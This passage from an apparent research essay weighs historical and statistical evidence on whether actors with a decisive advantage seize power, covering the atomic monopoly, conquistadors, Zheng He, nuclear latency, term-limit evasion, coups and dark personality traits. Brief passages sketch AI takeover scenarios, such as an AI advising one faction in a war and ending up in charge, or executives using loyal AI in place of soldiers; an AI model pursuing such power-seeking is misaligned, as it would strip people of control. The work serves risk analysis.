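Gentile, a historian of air power, writes that the idea of attacking the Soviet Union before it could build a bomb was widespread after 1945, but that leaders were often cryptic about it because striking first went against a powerful American ideal. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the wartime bomb project, was more explicit. He wrote in early 1946 that if Americans were "ruthlessly realistic" they would destroy any country's capacity to make atomic weapons unless it was a firm and trusted ally. In April 1948 Winston Churchill, then out of office, told the American ambassador in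 London that the West should order the Soviets out of Berlin and eastern Germany and threaten to raze their cities if they refused. John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped found game theory, was also a prominent advocate of a first strike, according to Dialogue Review.

Even Bertrand Russell, the British philosopher who later campaigned against nuclear weapons, came to favor threatening the Soviet Union with war. *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War* (Perkins, 1994) examines more than a dozen of his public statements. In September 1945 Russell wrote privately that the only thing that could save the world was an American war on Russia within two years and a world empire founded on the bomb, but that he "should not dream of advocating" it. By 1947 he was arguing that Western countries should form an alliance powerful enough to tell the Soviet Union to join or face war, and he thought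 the Soviets would probably give in. In May 1948 he still favored the threat, but wrote in another private letter that he did not think the Russians would yield without a war.

Scholars disagree about how to describe Russell's position. Lackey, in *Reply to Perkins on "Conditional Preventive War*," maintains that Russell called for preventive war. Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War against the USSR?*, thinks he proposed threatening war in order to prevent it. For Perkins, the moral difference depends on whether Russell expected the threat to work. That expectation matters more for judging Russell than for judging the risk. If he thought the Soviets had a 70 percent chance of yielding, his policy carried a 30 percent chance of atomic war. He admitted in 1959 that nobody can make such a threat without being ready to carry it out.

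Russell wanted a world government because he expected that rival states with atomic bombs would eventually destroy civilization, not because he wished to rule anyone. His case is a clear example of instrumental power-seeking, and it shows that a humane person can argue for world domination when the alternative looks like extinction.

The armed forces prepared for war, but this is little evidence of whether they meant to start one. Perkins writes that the Pentagon drew up secret plans for surprise attacks and names Trojan as an example. Harmon and colleagues, who consulted the plan itself, describe it as a response to a war that Soviet aggression had forced on the United States. The other joint war plans of the period also began with a Soviet attack.

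### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States offered to stop making atomic bombs and dispose of its existing ones after a system of international control was working. Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Truman had appointed to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or control all dangerous atomic activity, from uranium mines to reactors, and inspect every country. No member of the Security Council would be able to veto the punishment of a violator.

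The order of these steps was the main difficulty. The Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors and forgo its own bomb while the Americans still had theirs, and trust them to disarm later. Five days after Baruch spoke, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning the bomb and destroying all existing ones before setting up any system of control. Each government wanted the other to go first, as the theory of commitment problems would predict. Dialogue Review adds that Stalin could see that America's friends would outvote him in the Security Council. (It wrongly counts the Warsaw Pact, formed in 1955, among his allies in 1946.) When the commission voted in December, ten countries supported the plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in practice ended it.

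The Baruch Plan is some evidence of American restraint, because a government determined to dominate the world would probably not have offered to give up its best weapon. But the Americans risked little by making the offer if they expected Stalin to refuse. If he had accepted, the Soviet Union would have had no bomb, and the United States, as the only country that had ever built one, could have built another soonest. The plan would also have created a single authority over atomic energy that no state could block, which is close to a singleton by consent in that one field.

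### How the government answered the calls for war

During the Berlin blockade of 1948 and 1949, Truman supplied the city by air and neither used the atomic bomb nor openly threatened to. He also sent bombers to Britain of the type that had destroyed Hiroshima, but these could not carry atomic bombs. When the armed forces asked for custody of the atomic weapons, he refused, saying that he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to drop one. Dingman finds that American diplomats also avoided tactics that might have left Moscow no way to end the crisis without humiliation.

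The public argument over preventive war peaked only after the monopoly had ended. In August 1950 Francis Matthews, the secretary of the navy, said in a speech that Americans should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace. The State Department disowned the speech within a day or so. A week later the Air Force suspended General Orvil Anderson, the head of its Air War College, who had told a reporter that he could break up Russia's atomic bases in a week if ordered to. Truman then told the nation by radio that preventive war was a weapon of dictators, not of free countries.

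The fullest official reasoning is in *NSC 68*, a secret review of American strategy from April 1950. Paul Nitze of the State Department led the team that wrote it. According to *America's Cold Warrior*, he thought war considerably more likely at the time than he had the previous fall. The team considered four courses of action, one of which was to attack the Soviet Union soon, and rejected that option for two kinds of reason.

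Their military reason resembles the Harmon committee's. They thought American bombers could strike a powerful blow, but it would probably not make the Kremlin surrender, and Soviet forces could still overrun most of Europe and Asia. The war would be long and would ruin the countries it was meant to save. A surprise attack would also be "repugnant to many Americans". Many people at home, and a larger share in western Europe, would doubt that the war was just. Even after a victory, the United States would struggle to build a stable order and would be little closer to winning the ideological conflict with communism. Nitze's team wrote that these considerations "rule out an attack" unless a Soviet blow was already on its way, in which case the Americans should try to strike first.

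The moral objections in this passage are mostly ones that Nitze's team expected from voters and allies, and treated as a drawback of a surprise attack. The team did not write that they themselves found such an attack repugnant, so the passage is evidence of political limits on American leaders more than of the leaders' own values. The team also wanted a large and expensive military buildup, which gave them a reason to stress how weak the country was.

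### Values or weakness?

The United States may have held back because it was too weak to win, or because of its values and politics. Only in the first case should its restraint have faded as it grew stronger. Its stockpile rose from 170 bombs in 1949 to 841 in 1952. Dingman notes that in 1950 the Soviet Union could strike America only with one-way bomber flights or with bombs smuggled into harbors aboard merchant ships. The United States still did not attack the Soviet Union, even while fighting Soviet-armed forces in Korea. This favors the second explanation only slightly, because the Soviet Union now had bombs too and could have used them on Britain and western Europe, so the likely harm from a war had risen along with the chance of winning it.

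Threats are a better test than attacks, because they need fewer bombs. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, went to a conference in London in September 1945 hoping that the bomb would make the Soviets easier to deal with. Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, joked about it and conceded nothing. After that, Washington made little direct use of its monopoly in negotiations. Nitze's team wrote in 1950 that the country was "not prepared to threaten the use of our present atomic superiority" to force the Soviets into agreements. It wrote this right after saying that the United States could strike a powerful blow, so weakness alone does not explain this unwillingness. Truman's advisers may also have feared that Stalin would call their bluff, leaving them to choose between humiliation and a war they might not win.

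Truman strongly objected to starting an atomic war, but his objection to the weapon was not absolute. In July 1948 he told David Lilienthal, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, that the bomb was not a military weapon, because it was used to wipe out women, children and unarmed people. Two months later he assured Forrestal that he would order its use if he had to. On the first night of the Korean crisis in June 1950, he asked for plans for an atomic attack in case the Soviet Union entered the war, and Dingman notes that nobody in the room objected.

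Marc Trachtenberg's *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988) gives reason to doubt that American values ruled out preventive war entirely. He found that officials took the idea seriously for years, and that their worry about losing the nuclear lead affected American policy into 1954. In September 1953 President Eisenhower wondered in a memorandum whether duty to future generations might require starting a war at the most favorable moment. A year later he said publicly that he would not listen seriously to anyone who proposed preventive war. George Quester, in *Nuclear Monopoly* (2000), treats the failure to exploit the monopoly as a puzzle and considers several possible explanations, including moral scruples and doubts about the bomb's power.

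A simple calculation shows why the case can't settle the question. Suppose a historian starts by thinking that Truman's government was equally likely to be restrained or ambitious, and that a restrained government would never attack. If the odds of victory were so poor that even an ambitious government would have held back nine times out of ten, four years without an attack raise the chance that the government was restrained only from 50 to 53 percent. If the odds were good enough that an ambitious government would have held back only two times out of ten, that chance rises to 83 percent. The historian therefore has to know how good the odds were to infer the motive, and most of the evidence suggests they were poor.

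A third explanation is that American officials thought they had time. In the summer of 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency still considered 1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. The Soviet test came within weeks, ending the monopoly before most officials had felt any urgency about deciding whether to exploit it.

Groves knew more about the stockpile than almost anyone, and his doctrine would still have meant attacking a hostile country that began to build bombs. Truman did not accept it, but a different president with the same capability might have acted differently. That president would probably not have ended up ruling the world. On the Harmon committee's figures, a more ambitious president would have raised the chance of a third world war by much more than the chance of American domination. An actor's motives can therefore greatly affect whether there is a catastrophe, even when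 the actor lacks the capability to dominate.

One country under one president is weak evidence for a general rule. *Rethinking the Bomb* (2019) argues that neither the leading theories nor the histories fully explain the main choices American leaders have made about nuclear weapons. Many other states could later have built a bomb but did not, and they provide more cases, though they faced a smaller temptation.

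### Cortés and Pizarro

In the Spanish conquests in America, by contrast, a strong motive seems to have overcome small numbers. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and two years later he held Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa with 168 men. Both expeditions were private ventures whose members hoped for gold, land and native labor. Cortés himself decided on conquest, since the governor of Cuba had sent him to explore and trade, then tried to stop him.

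In a 2020 essay, Daniel Kokotajlo treats Cortés, Pizarro and the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque as precedents for a small group using a moderate lead in technology and experience to take over a much larger society. Historians mainly object that disease weakened the defenders and that the Spaniards did not win alone. Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan in 1520 and killed a large part of its people, including the emperor who had just driven the Spaniards out. An epidemic may also have killed Atahualpa's father and so set off the civil war that Pizarro encountered. Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), stresses that native allies vastly outnumbered the Spaniards. Tens of thousands of Tlaxcalans and other enemies of the Aztecs besieged Tenochtitlan beside fewer than a thousand Spaniards. Cortés also received several hundred Spanish reinforcements, many of them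 from a force sent to arrest him.

Kokotajlo answers both objections. Albuquerque seized major ports around the Indian Ocean without help from disease, though he did not take over empires. In the discussion of Grace's guide, Kokotajlo wrote that an AI taking over the world would have allies too. It might advise one human faction in a war against the others and be in charge when the war ended. The same is true of human groups that use AI. An ambitious minority can gain a lot of power by exploiting other people's conflicts, even if its allies have different aims. The Tlaxcalans did not share Cortés's motive. They wanted to defeat the Aztecs, and many of them expected to be partners afterwards rather than subjects.

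But other conquistadors with much the same weapons and aims as Cortés failed. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men inland in Florida, and only four of them ever reached Mexico. Hernando de Soto, who had grown rich with Pizarro in Peru, later spent three years marching some 600 men through what is now the American South, and died there without founding a colony. Neither man found a rich empire whose ruler he could seize and whose enemies he could recruit. Anyone who studies only Cortés and Pizarro, whose expeditions succeeded, will overrate what a small, determined group can do.

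### Ming China

Between 1405 and 1433 the Chinese admiral Zheng He led seven voyages to Southeast Asia, India, Arabia and East Africa. The first fleet carried more than 27,000 men. Vasco da Gama had about 170 when he reached India from Portugal in 1498. Within a generation the Portuguese had forts from Mozambique to Malacca. China founded no such empire, and after 1433 its government stopped the voyages.

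The Chinese government presents Zheng He as an envoy of peace, and Joseph Needham, the British historian of Chinese science, contrasted his conduct favorably with Portuguese violence. Geoff Wade's *The Zheng He Voyages: A Reassessment* (2005) disputes this peaceful image. Most of Zheng He's men were soldiers, and they destroyed the fleet of a Chinese strongman in Sumatra in 1407, carried off a ruler from Sri Lanka in 1411, and later intervened in a Sumatran war over the throne. Wade calls the policy a kind of early colonialism aimed at controlling ports and trade routes. Edward Dreyer's *Zheng He* (2007) also concludes that the fleets were meant to frighten foreign rulers into paying tribute to the emperor.

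On either account, the emperor wanted foreign rulers to send envoys and gifts, which were easier to obtain than territory. Once a ruler sent them, the fleet could sail home. The voyages were also expensive, civil officials resented the court eunuchs who ran them, and the Mongols on the northern border were a more urgent danger. It is hard to say how much of China's restraint overseas came from modest aims and how much from the cost of anything larger.

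The Yongle emperor, who sent out the first six fleets, apparently had no objection to conquest as such, since he invaded Vietnam in 1406 and annexed it the next year. The Vietnamese fought back for most of two decades, and his grandson gave the country up in 1427.

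## Statistical evidence: how often states and leaders take power within their reach

A historian can find a single case, such as Truman, Cortés or the Yongle emperor, to support almost any view of human ambition. A larger set of cases gives a base rate, which is how often something has happened in similar past cases. No such set exists for actors with a decisive strategic advantage, because probably no one has ever had such an advantage. The closest substitutes are states that could have built nuclear weapons, presidents whose last permitted term was ending, and officers and leaders who tried to seize power illegally.

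### States that could build the bomb

A nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. A country can enrich natural uranium, or it can reprocess used reactor fuel to extract plutonium, and similar plants also serve civilian power stations. A country that has such plants but no bomb has a latent capability, meaning that it could acquire a weapon but has not. *Almost nuclear* (Fuhrmann and Tkach, 2015) found 31 countries that could enrich or reprocess at some time between 1939 and 2012. *Atomic Ambiguity* compares these with the 13 countries that have ever had nuclear weapons. Three of the 13, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, only inherited theirs when the Soviet Union broke up, and soon gave them up. The other ten, about a third as many as the 31, built their own.

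More countries have tried to build nuclear weapons than have succeeded. Singh and Way (2004), in *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, distinguish between exploring, pursuing and acquiring the bomb. They count roughly two dozen countries that explored it and 16 or 17 that pursued it, meaning that their leaders decided to get a bomb or began work that had no other use. Iraq, Libya and South Korea pursued the bomb but never built one. Nearly all the countries that pursued it could enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel at some point, so about half of the countries with that capability pursued the bomb.

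But this figure overstates how tempting the capability is. The United States, the Soviet Union and China built their first plants to make bombs, so the motive came before the capability. Countries that acquired plants for other reasons are better evidence of temptation, and many of them never built a bomb. Germany, Japan and the Netherlands, for example, have enriched uranium for decades without doing so. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, reports that more countries are now considering enrichment because they fear losing their supply of reactor fuel, as Russia has over 40 percent of the world's enrichment capacity.

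The number of countries able to build nuclear weapons is uncertain. Sagan (2010) criticized loose and misleading counts, such as Greenpeace's 2005 statement that 35 to 40 countries could do so within months. If 40 countries had the capability, the ten that built nuclear weapons would be a quarter of them instead of a third.

### Capability or demand?

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Many countries became able to build them, but only about seven had done so by the end of that decade, so capability alone was a poor predictor of which countries would acquire them.

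Scholars have therefore looked at why states want the bomb. In a 1996 article, Scott Sagan set out three explanations: a state may fear an enemy, officials and scientists at home may gain from a bomb program, or leaders may see the bomb as the mark of a modern power. In *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* (2006), Jacques Hymans traced the motive to individual leaders. He analyzed speeches by leaders of Argentina, Australia, France and India, and concluded that those who decided to build the bomb were "oppositional nationalists". Such a leader deeply fears a foreign enemy and so thinks the bomb is necessary, but also takes pride in the nation as at least the enemy's equal and so thinks it can build one. Hymans thought so few countries have the bomb because few leaders feel both strongly.

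If Hymans is right, replacing one leader can change the outcome even when the laboratories stay the same. But he studied four countries in depth, and his method requires closely reading each leader's speeches, so his theory is hard to test on the rest of the world.

Statistical studies cover many more countries and find that capability and demand both matter in whether a country seeks nuclear weapons. Singh and Way found that countries were more likely to seek them if they faced military threats, had no great power to protect them and traded little with the rest of the world. Economic development also made countries more likely to seek them. Jo and Gartzke (2007) measured capability by factors such as uranium deposits, engineers and electricity production. They found that this capability and fear for security both predicted which countries started weapons programs.

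Dictatorships dominated by one person have been substantially more likely than other governments to pursue nuclear weapons, according to Way and Weeks's *Making it Personal* (2012). The paper reports that earlier studies had repeatedly found little or no difference between democracies and dictatorships as a whole. Personal dictators may be more ambitious than other rulers, or they may have fewer colleagues who can refuse them.

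Capability might also create the motive. *Spreading Temptation* examined more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000 and found that countries that received peaceful nuclear help were more likely to start a weapons program, especially if they also faced threats. This resembles Forethought's suggestion that leaders may consider a coup only once they have the means. But a government that already wants a bomb has good reason to ask for civilian help, so the motive may again have come first. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) suggests that civilian power programs might even restrain a country, because they attract foreign scrutiny and because a government that depends on imported fuel and reactors has more to lose from sanctions.

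None of these accounts predicts well. Analysts at PNNL, an American government laboratory, tested a model by using data from a past year to estimate which stage each country had reached. They compared the estimates with Singh and Way's record and acknowledged that the model was not perfectly calibrated. Mark Bell found in *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation* (2016) that few of the factors in earlier studies did much to improve predictions. Even high accuracy would prove little, because new weapons programs are rare. In 6,000 country-years with 16 new programs, someone who always predicted "no program" would be right 99.7 percent of the time and would miss every program.

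The data also make it hard to separate motive from capability. Jo and Gartzke count Egypt as having no nuclear weapons program because it failed to obtain the large reactors needed for plutonium. That is reasonable for a list of programs, but anyone who uses it to measure ambition will mistake Egypt's failure for restraint. Gartzke and Kroenig note that researchers mostly use or refine the same few measures, so a shared error could affect many studies.

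The nuclear record is mainly evidence about defensive power-seeking, and we could learn little from even perfect data on it about the wish to dominate. A small arsenal protects a country from invasion but does not let it rule its neighbors, and many countries that sought one feared a stronger enemy.

### Presidents who must leave office

Term limits come closer to testing leaders' motives when they have an opportunity to keep power, because every president who reaches the limit faces the same choice of whether to leave. In *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020) identified 234 occasions in 106 countries between 2000 and 2018 when a president's last permitted term ran out. They used news reports and scholarly work to find out what each president did.

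*The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* reports 60 attempts to get around the limit, about two thirds of which succeeded. The essay describes the share of leaders who tried as about a third, although 60 is 26 percent of 234. For countries other than the strongest democracies, it puts that share at about half.

| Main method | Attempts | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the constitution | 40 | 60% |
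| Write a new constitution and restart the count of terms | 5 | 100% |
| Have judges reinterpret the limit | 6 | 83% |
| Install a successor the president can control | 6 | 33% |
| Delay the election | 3 | 100% |

In 46 of the 60 attempts, the president had first come to power in a democratic election. None of the presidents openly ignored the constitution. In Rwanda, millions of people signed petitions asking for Paul Kagame to stay in office, parliament drafted an amendment, and 98.9 percent of voters approved it. Kagame waited until after the vote to announce that he would run again, and presented himself as reluctant. If leaders use AI to entrench themselves, their first steps may also look lawful.

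Sixteen of the 40 amendments proposed to abolish term limits altogether, and all 16 passed. Fifteen proposed to add a single term, and 11 of those failed. Versteeg and colleagues think this is because presidents who are able to abolish the limit usually do so, while weaker ones ask for less. A president who asks for only one more term may therefore want more but lack the votes to get it.

The same problem affects those who never tried. Jerry Rawlings of Ghana later admitted that he had wanted to stay but did not try because he knew he would fail. Versteeg and colleagues rightly do not count him as making an attempt, but he had the motive. Suppose only half of the 234 presidents saw a fair chance of success, that ambition was equally common in both halves, and that every ambitious president with a fair chance tried. Then 60 attempts among 117 presidents mean that 51 percent were ambitious,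 about twice the 26 percent who made an attempt. That 26 percent is better read as a minimum for the share of presidents who would stay if staying were easy.

Other presidents do seem to have left willingly. Brazil's Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva turned down his supporters' proposal for a third consecutive term, even though he was very popular at the time. Some leaders want to set an example, and others look forward to retirement or to honors such as the Ibrahim Prize, which rewards African leaders who govern well and leave on time.

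Attempts to overstay are rarer in strong democracies. Presidents there may be less inclined to try, perhaps because they have learned to see overstaying as shameful, and they may also expect to fail, because parties, newspapers and voters can stop them. When attempts failed elsewhere, the usual cause was popular resistance, as in Burkina Faso, where protesters set fire to the parliament building. The only court to stop an attempt was Colombia's constitutional court, while courts contributed to about 30 percent of the successful attempts.

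A president who overstays his term is also trying to keep power he already has, often with the support of many voters. Trying to rule foreign countries goes much further, so a president's willingness to overstay does not prove that he would attempt it.

### Coups against the leader

A coup is a more drastic step, because those who attempt one risk prison or death. Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, define a coup as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other members of the state elite to remove the chief executive. They checked the events in 14 earlier lists against news reports and threw out hundreds that were rumors, protests or rebellions. This left 457 attempts in 94 countries. Just under half succeeded, meaning the plotters held power for at least seven days.

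Those figures depend on what counts as an attempt. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies from 1945 to early 2026. Plotters who acted succeeded 54 percent of the time, but the success rate falls to 41 percent if the conspiracies count as failures. Powell and Thyne still update their list, most recently for an attempt in Niger in August 2026, and have announced substantial revisions.

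A list of coups also leaves out everyone who could have attempted one and chose not to. Unlike the study of presidential term limits, it therefore can't show what share of officers with an opportunity would take it. *Leadership Transitions and Survival* found that the expected chance of success significantly affects whether anyone attempts a coup, so the recorded attempts probably had better odds than coups that were never attempted.

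Even so, half of the attempts failed. Since that is an average, some plotters must have gone ahead with worse than even odds, knowing they might be shot. They may have been overconfident or felt cornered. *Coup d'État and Democracy* explains coups partly by the danger that leaders and their rivals pose to each other. An officer who expects a purge may strike first even if he would rather stay out of politics, which is defensive power-seeking on a small scale. Democratic limits on the leader remove one reason for a coup by making a purge less likely, but they also make it harder for the leader to crush a plot. The article finds that, on balance, such limits do not make coup attempts less frequent, and that attempts against democracies succeed much more often.

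Using a different dataset, Colpus, Timoneda reports that nearly three quarters of coup attempts since 1946 took place in dictatorships. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding about democratic limits, because dictatorships also tend to be poorer. In *Varieties of Coups D'état* (2021), Chin, Carter and Wright, who compiled Colpus, separate coups that replace the whole regime from those that only reshuffle its leaders, and find that poverty predicts only the first kind. A rich country may therefore still be exposed to coups by people inside the regime who want to lead it.

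### Sitting leaders who seize more power

In a self-coup, a sitting leader illegally attacks the institutions that limit their power, such as parliament or the courts. Goldsmith (2024), in *Power Grabs from the Top*, verified 147 self-coups that took place between 1950 and 2022 and found large discrepancies among existing lists. John Chin and Joe Wright, two of the researchers behind Colpus, wrote in Asia Times that democratically elected leaders had attempted 46 since 1945, a third of them in the past decade.

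More than four in five of those 46 succeeded. Sitting leaders command the police and the army, so they start closer to the goal than a colonel attempting a coup. They may also wait for better odds, because they have more to lose. Only one of the elected leaders who failed stayed in office for more than a year.

A self-coup can fail in a democracy, as one did in South Korea. On December 3, 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly, where the opposition had a majority. All 190 members who reached the chamber, including 18 from Yoon's own party, voted to end martial law, and it lasted only a few hours. Chin and Wright found it very unusual that Yoon had acted without first winning over his party's leaders. The Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025.

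### How safe are mature democracies?

Only 12 of the 457 coup attempts that Powell and Thyne recorded took place in Europe, and four of those succeeded. Chin and Wright add that self-coups rarely happen in long-established democracies, though they count Donald Trump's efforts to overturn the 2020 election as an attempted self-coup.

Age seems to protect a democracy better against its army than against its elected leaders. *Which Democracies Will Last?* (Svolik, 2014) found that the risk of a military coup in new democracies eventually falls sharply and stays low, but found no such drop in the risk of a takeover by the incumbent. The United States is a very old democracy and has most of the leading AI companies, so its good record is reassuring, though less so about a president who controls loyal AI than about a general.

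### What carries over to AI

The rarity of power grabs in rich democracies may reflect poor odds more than weak motives. Latin America's history of coups supports this. The Conversation's *No coups occurred in 2018. Will next year be so stable?* (2018) reports that the region had 142 coup attempts after 1950, but only five of them came after 2000. The rate fell from about 2.7 a year to about one every four years. Coups probably became harder to carry out or less rewarding, since officers are unlikely to have become ten times less ambitious in a generation. If AI made coups easy again, many people who now seem content might turn out to want power.

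Besides reducing the need for cooperators, AI could change who can attempt a coup. *Coup leaders* (Eschenauer-Engler and Herre, 2026) finds that soldiers led most coups between 1950 and 2020 and that civilians led only a few. Civilians have seldom commanded the force a coup requires, so this finding may offer little reassurance about AI executives, who are civilians. An executive whose AI systems could replace soldiers would be in a position that hardly anyone in these records has held.

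The prize would also be far larger, the whole world instead of one country. That matters more to leaders who always want more power than to those who mainly want to keep their wealth and stay out of prison. The data can't distinguish these two kinds of leaders, because no president or colonel in it had the chance to take over the world.

The cases are also not independent of one another, so hundreds of them may contain no more information than a few dozen independent ones. The 457 coup attempts took place in only 94 countries, an average of nearly five each, and one coup often leads to another. Colombia's Álvaro Uribe appears twice in the study of term limits, because he won an extra term in 2006 and failed to win another in 2010. Countries also imitate and fear one another, as when India's nuclear program spurred Pakistan's.

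### Which comparison group?

If we use base rates to estimate how likely a head of government is to use AI to seize lasting power, the answer depends heavily on which past cases seem similar.

| Comparison group | Share that made an attempt |
|---|---|
| Countries in a given year, 1950–2010 (coup attempts) | about 5% |
| Countries at any time, 1950–2010 (at least one coup attempt) | about half |
| Presidents at their term limit, 2000–2018 | 26% |
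| The same, without the strongest democracies | about half |
| American presidents at their term limit, 2000–2018 | 0 of 3 |
| Countries able to enrich or reprocess, 1939–2012 (pursued the bomb) | about half |

The top two rows are based on the same coups. Assuming an average of about 140 independent countries, 457 attempts in 61 years is a rate of about 5 percent per country per year. But over the whole period, 94 of the roughly 190 countries that existed by 2010, or about half, had at least one attempt. Which figure is more suitable depends on whether the danger lasts for a year or for decades.

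A narrower comparison group is more similar to the case in question but has fewer members. For example, Bill Clinton, George W. Bush and Barack Obama all left office on time. If each had had an even chance of trying to stay, there would still have been a one-in-eight chance that none of them tried, so their record can't rule out a high rate of attempts.

The choice of group can change the estimated chance of domination tenfold. The earlier illustration assumed a 0.2 chance that the option to dominate exists and a 0.5 chance that an attempt succeeds. With those figures, an attempt rate of 5 percent gives a 0.005 chance of domination, 26 percent gives 0.026, and 50 percent gives 0.05.

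The presidents outside the strongest democracies are probably the best guide to how leaders behave when they already hold power and see a realistic way to keep it. About half of them tried to keep it. If that split reflects what they wanted, motive makes a large difference among people with similar opportunities. But some of those who left, like Rawlings, did so only because they were unlikely to succeed, and a decisive strategic advantage would make success likely.

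## Psychological evidence on people who gain power

The presidents who tried to outstay their terms may have reached office because they wanted power, or holding office may have changed what they wanted. If the first explanation is right, a country or company could make itself safer by choosing its leaders more carefully. But if power itself makes people ambitious, carefully chosen leaders would end up much like the ones they replaced, and only limits on their power would help.

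### The power motive

Psychologists use the term "power motive" for a lasting desire to influence, control or impress other people. David McClelland, who did the most to establish the idea, doubted that people know or will admit what drives them, so he had participants write short stories about pictures and counted how often the characters tried to persuade, impress or control somebody. He also distinguished a personal form of the motive, in which someone enjoys dominating others, from a social form, in which someone wants influence for the good of a group. The personal form is close to intrinsic power-seeking.

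In *Leadership Motive Pattern and Long-Term Success in Management* (1982), McClelland and Richard Boyatzis tested whether the power motive helps people rise. They scored stories that managers had written when they joined AT&T, then checked how far those managers had risen 8 and 16 years later. Managers who cared more about power than about being liked, and who also showed self-restraint, tended to rise higher, except in engineering jobs.

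David Winter of the University of Michigan applied the same kind of scoring to presidents' speeches instead of written stories. He scored every inaugural address since George Washington's for signs of three motives: power, achievement and affiliation, which is the need to connect with others. According to slides by the psychologist Simonton (2015), presidents with high power scores were more likely to enter wars and gain territory, and less likely to conclude peace agreements. Those with high affiliation scores concluded more peace agreements, but they also gave jobs to friends and had more scandals.

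The University of Michigan's *War Motives* compares nine crises that led to war with nine similar crises that did not, and reports that leaders used more power imagery and less affiliation imagery in the crises that ended in war. Chance alone would produce differences that large less than one time in a thousand. Some of the pairs are open to question, because the peaceful outcome may only have postponed a war. For example, American senators reached a compromise over slavery in 1850 but failed to reach another in 1861, and civil war followed. According to a letter in the journal Inference, the difference in what senators said on the two occasions is still informative, because the compromise did delay war.

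It is less clear that these scores measure a lasting motive. In July 1914, the power score minus the affiliation score in British and German messages rose from −8.3 early in the crisis to 3.3 late in it. In the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the same figure for American and Soviet messages fell from 10.7 to −10.5. A prediction based only on the early messages would have been peace in 1914 and war in 1962. Scores also change over a career. According to the University of Michigan's *Political psychologist analyzes what makes Bill and Bob run* (2007), Winter found that power had become more important to Bill Clinton and less important to Bob Dole, his opponent in the 1996 election. A leader who has already decided to fight will probably talk more about strength, so the imagery may result from the decision rather than cause it. Speechwriters also choose many of the scored words.

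Nor do the scores show that presidents want power more than other people do, because they compare presidents only with one another.

### How common are dark traits?

A second line of research concerns personality traits that make people more willing to harm others. Psychopathy combines callousness and a lack of guilt with boldness and impulsiveness. Narcissism is an inflated sense of one's importance and of what one deserves. Machiavellianism is a readiness to manipulate people for one's own ends. Psychologists call these three traits the Dark Triad, or the Dark Tetrad when they add sadism, pleasure in other people's suffering.

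*What is malevolence*, an essay on how dark traits might affect the long-term future, cites research that found all four traits to be associated with a stronger motivation to gain power, although none of them is the same thing as wanting power. The essay also collects estimates of how many people have strongly elevated traits.

| What researchers counted | People studied | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy, by any test | 11,497 adults in 16 samples | 4.5% |
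| Psychopathy, by a stricter checklist that stresses crime | Some of the same samples | 1.2% |
| Narcissistic personality disorder, if at least one symptom causes problems | 43,093 American adults | 6.2% |
| The same disorder, if every symptom counted must cause problems or distress | The same adults | 1.0% |
| Average answer of at least 4 out of 5 on a test of dark traits in general | Over 2 million visitors to a website | about 3% |

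The estimates vary so much because these traits are a matter of degree, like height, and researchers disagree about where to draw the line. The 4.5 percent estimate for psychopathy is also uncertain, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 7.9 percent. Most of the figures rely on self-reports, and people who are good at deceiving others have good reason to give answers that make them seem harmless.

Even so, strongly elevated traits are common enough to matter. If 4.5 percent of people have them, a random group of 20 has a 60 percent chance of including at least one such person.

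### Do people with dark traits reach the top?

*Shall We Serve the Dark Lords* (Landay, Harms and Crede, 2019) combined 92 samples and found only a weak positive correlation between psychopathic tendencies and becoming a leader, and a weak negative one with being an effective leader. Men with such tendencies were slightly more likely to become leaders, but women were not. In a summary for general readers, Landay and Harms conclude that the average chief executive is unlikely to be a psychopath, although popular books and articles often suggest that psychopaths run many large companies. Landay and Harms add that organizations are failing to screen out men who are psychopaths.

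*Correlates of psychopathic personality traits in everyday life*, an online survey of about 3,400 people, found a weak correlation of 0.13 between psychopathy scores and the number of leadership positions people had held, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Psychopathy scores therefore account for less than 2 percent of the variation in the number of positions held.

But a weak correlation can have a larger effect at the very top. Suppose 4.5 percent of people have strongly elevated psychopathic traits, these traits correlate with power at 0.13, and both follow a bell curve. Then about 9 percent of the most powerful 1 percent of people would have such traits, rising to about 14 percent of the most powerful one in a million. So selection could double or triple the share of such people at the top, though most people there would still not have these traits.

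The calculation assumes that the relationship stays the same at high levels of psychopathy, which is doubtful. Landay and colleagues found that the relationship curves slightly, and Landay and Harms suggest that moderate boldness may help a leader while too much recklessness does harm. Severe psychopathy more often leads to prison or homelessness than to high office. The result also depends on how researchers measure leadership. *Motivation to Lead as Mediator of Relations Between the Dark Triad* points out that psychopathy was associated with the number of formal positions people had held, but not with whether their peers saw them as leaders.

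Narcissism is more clearly linked to gaining power. Grijalva, Harms and colleagues (2014), in *Narcissism and Leadership*, found that narcissists were more likely to become leaders but no more likely to lead well. They often make a strong first impression, which helps them more in an interview or an election than once they are in the job.

Few politicians have taken such tests themselves. *What is malevolence* reports one exception, in which candidates for German state parliaments scored 0.5 to 0.7 points higher than students on a five-point measure of dark traits. Students are a poor comparison for middle-aged politicians, but the candidates' scores come from their own answers.

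### Judging leaders from a distance

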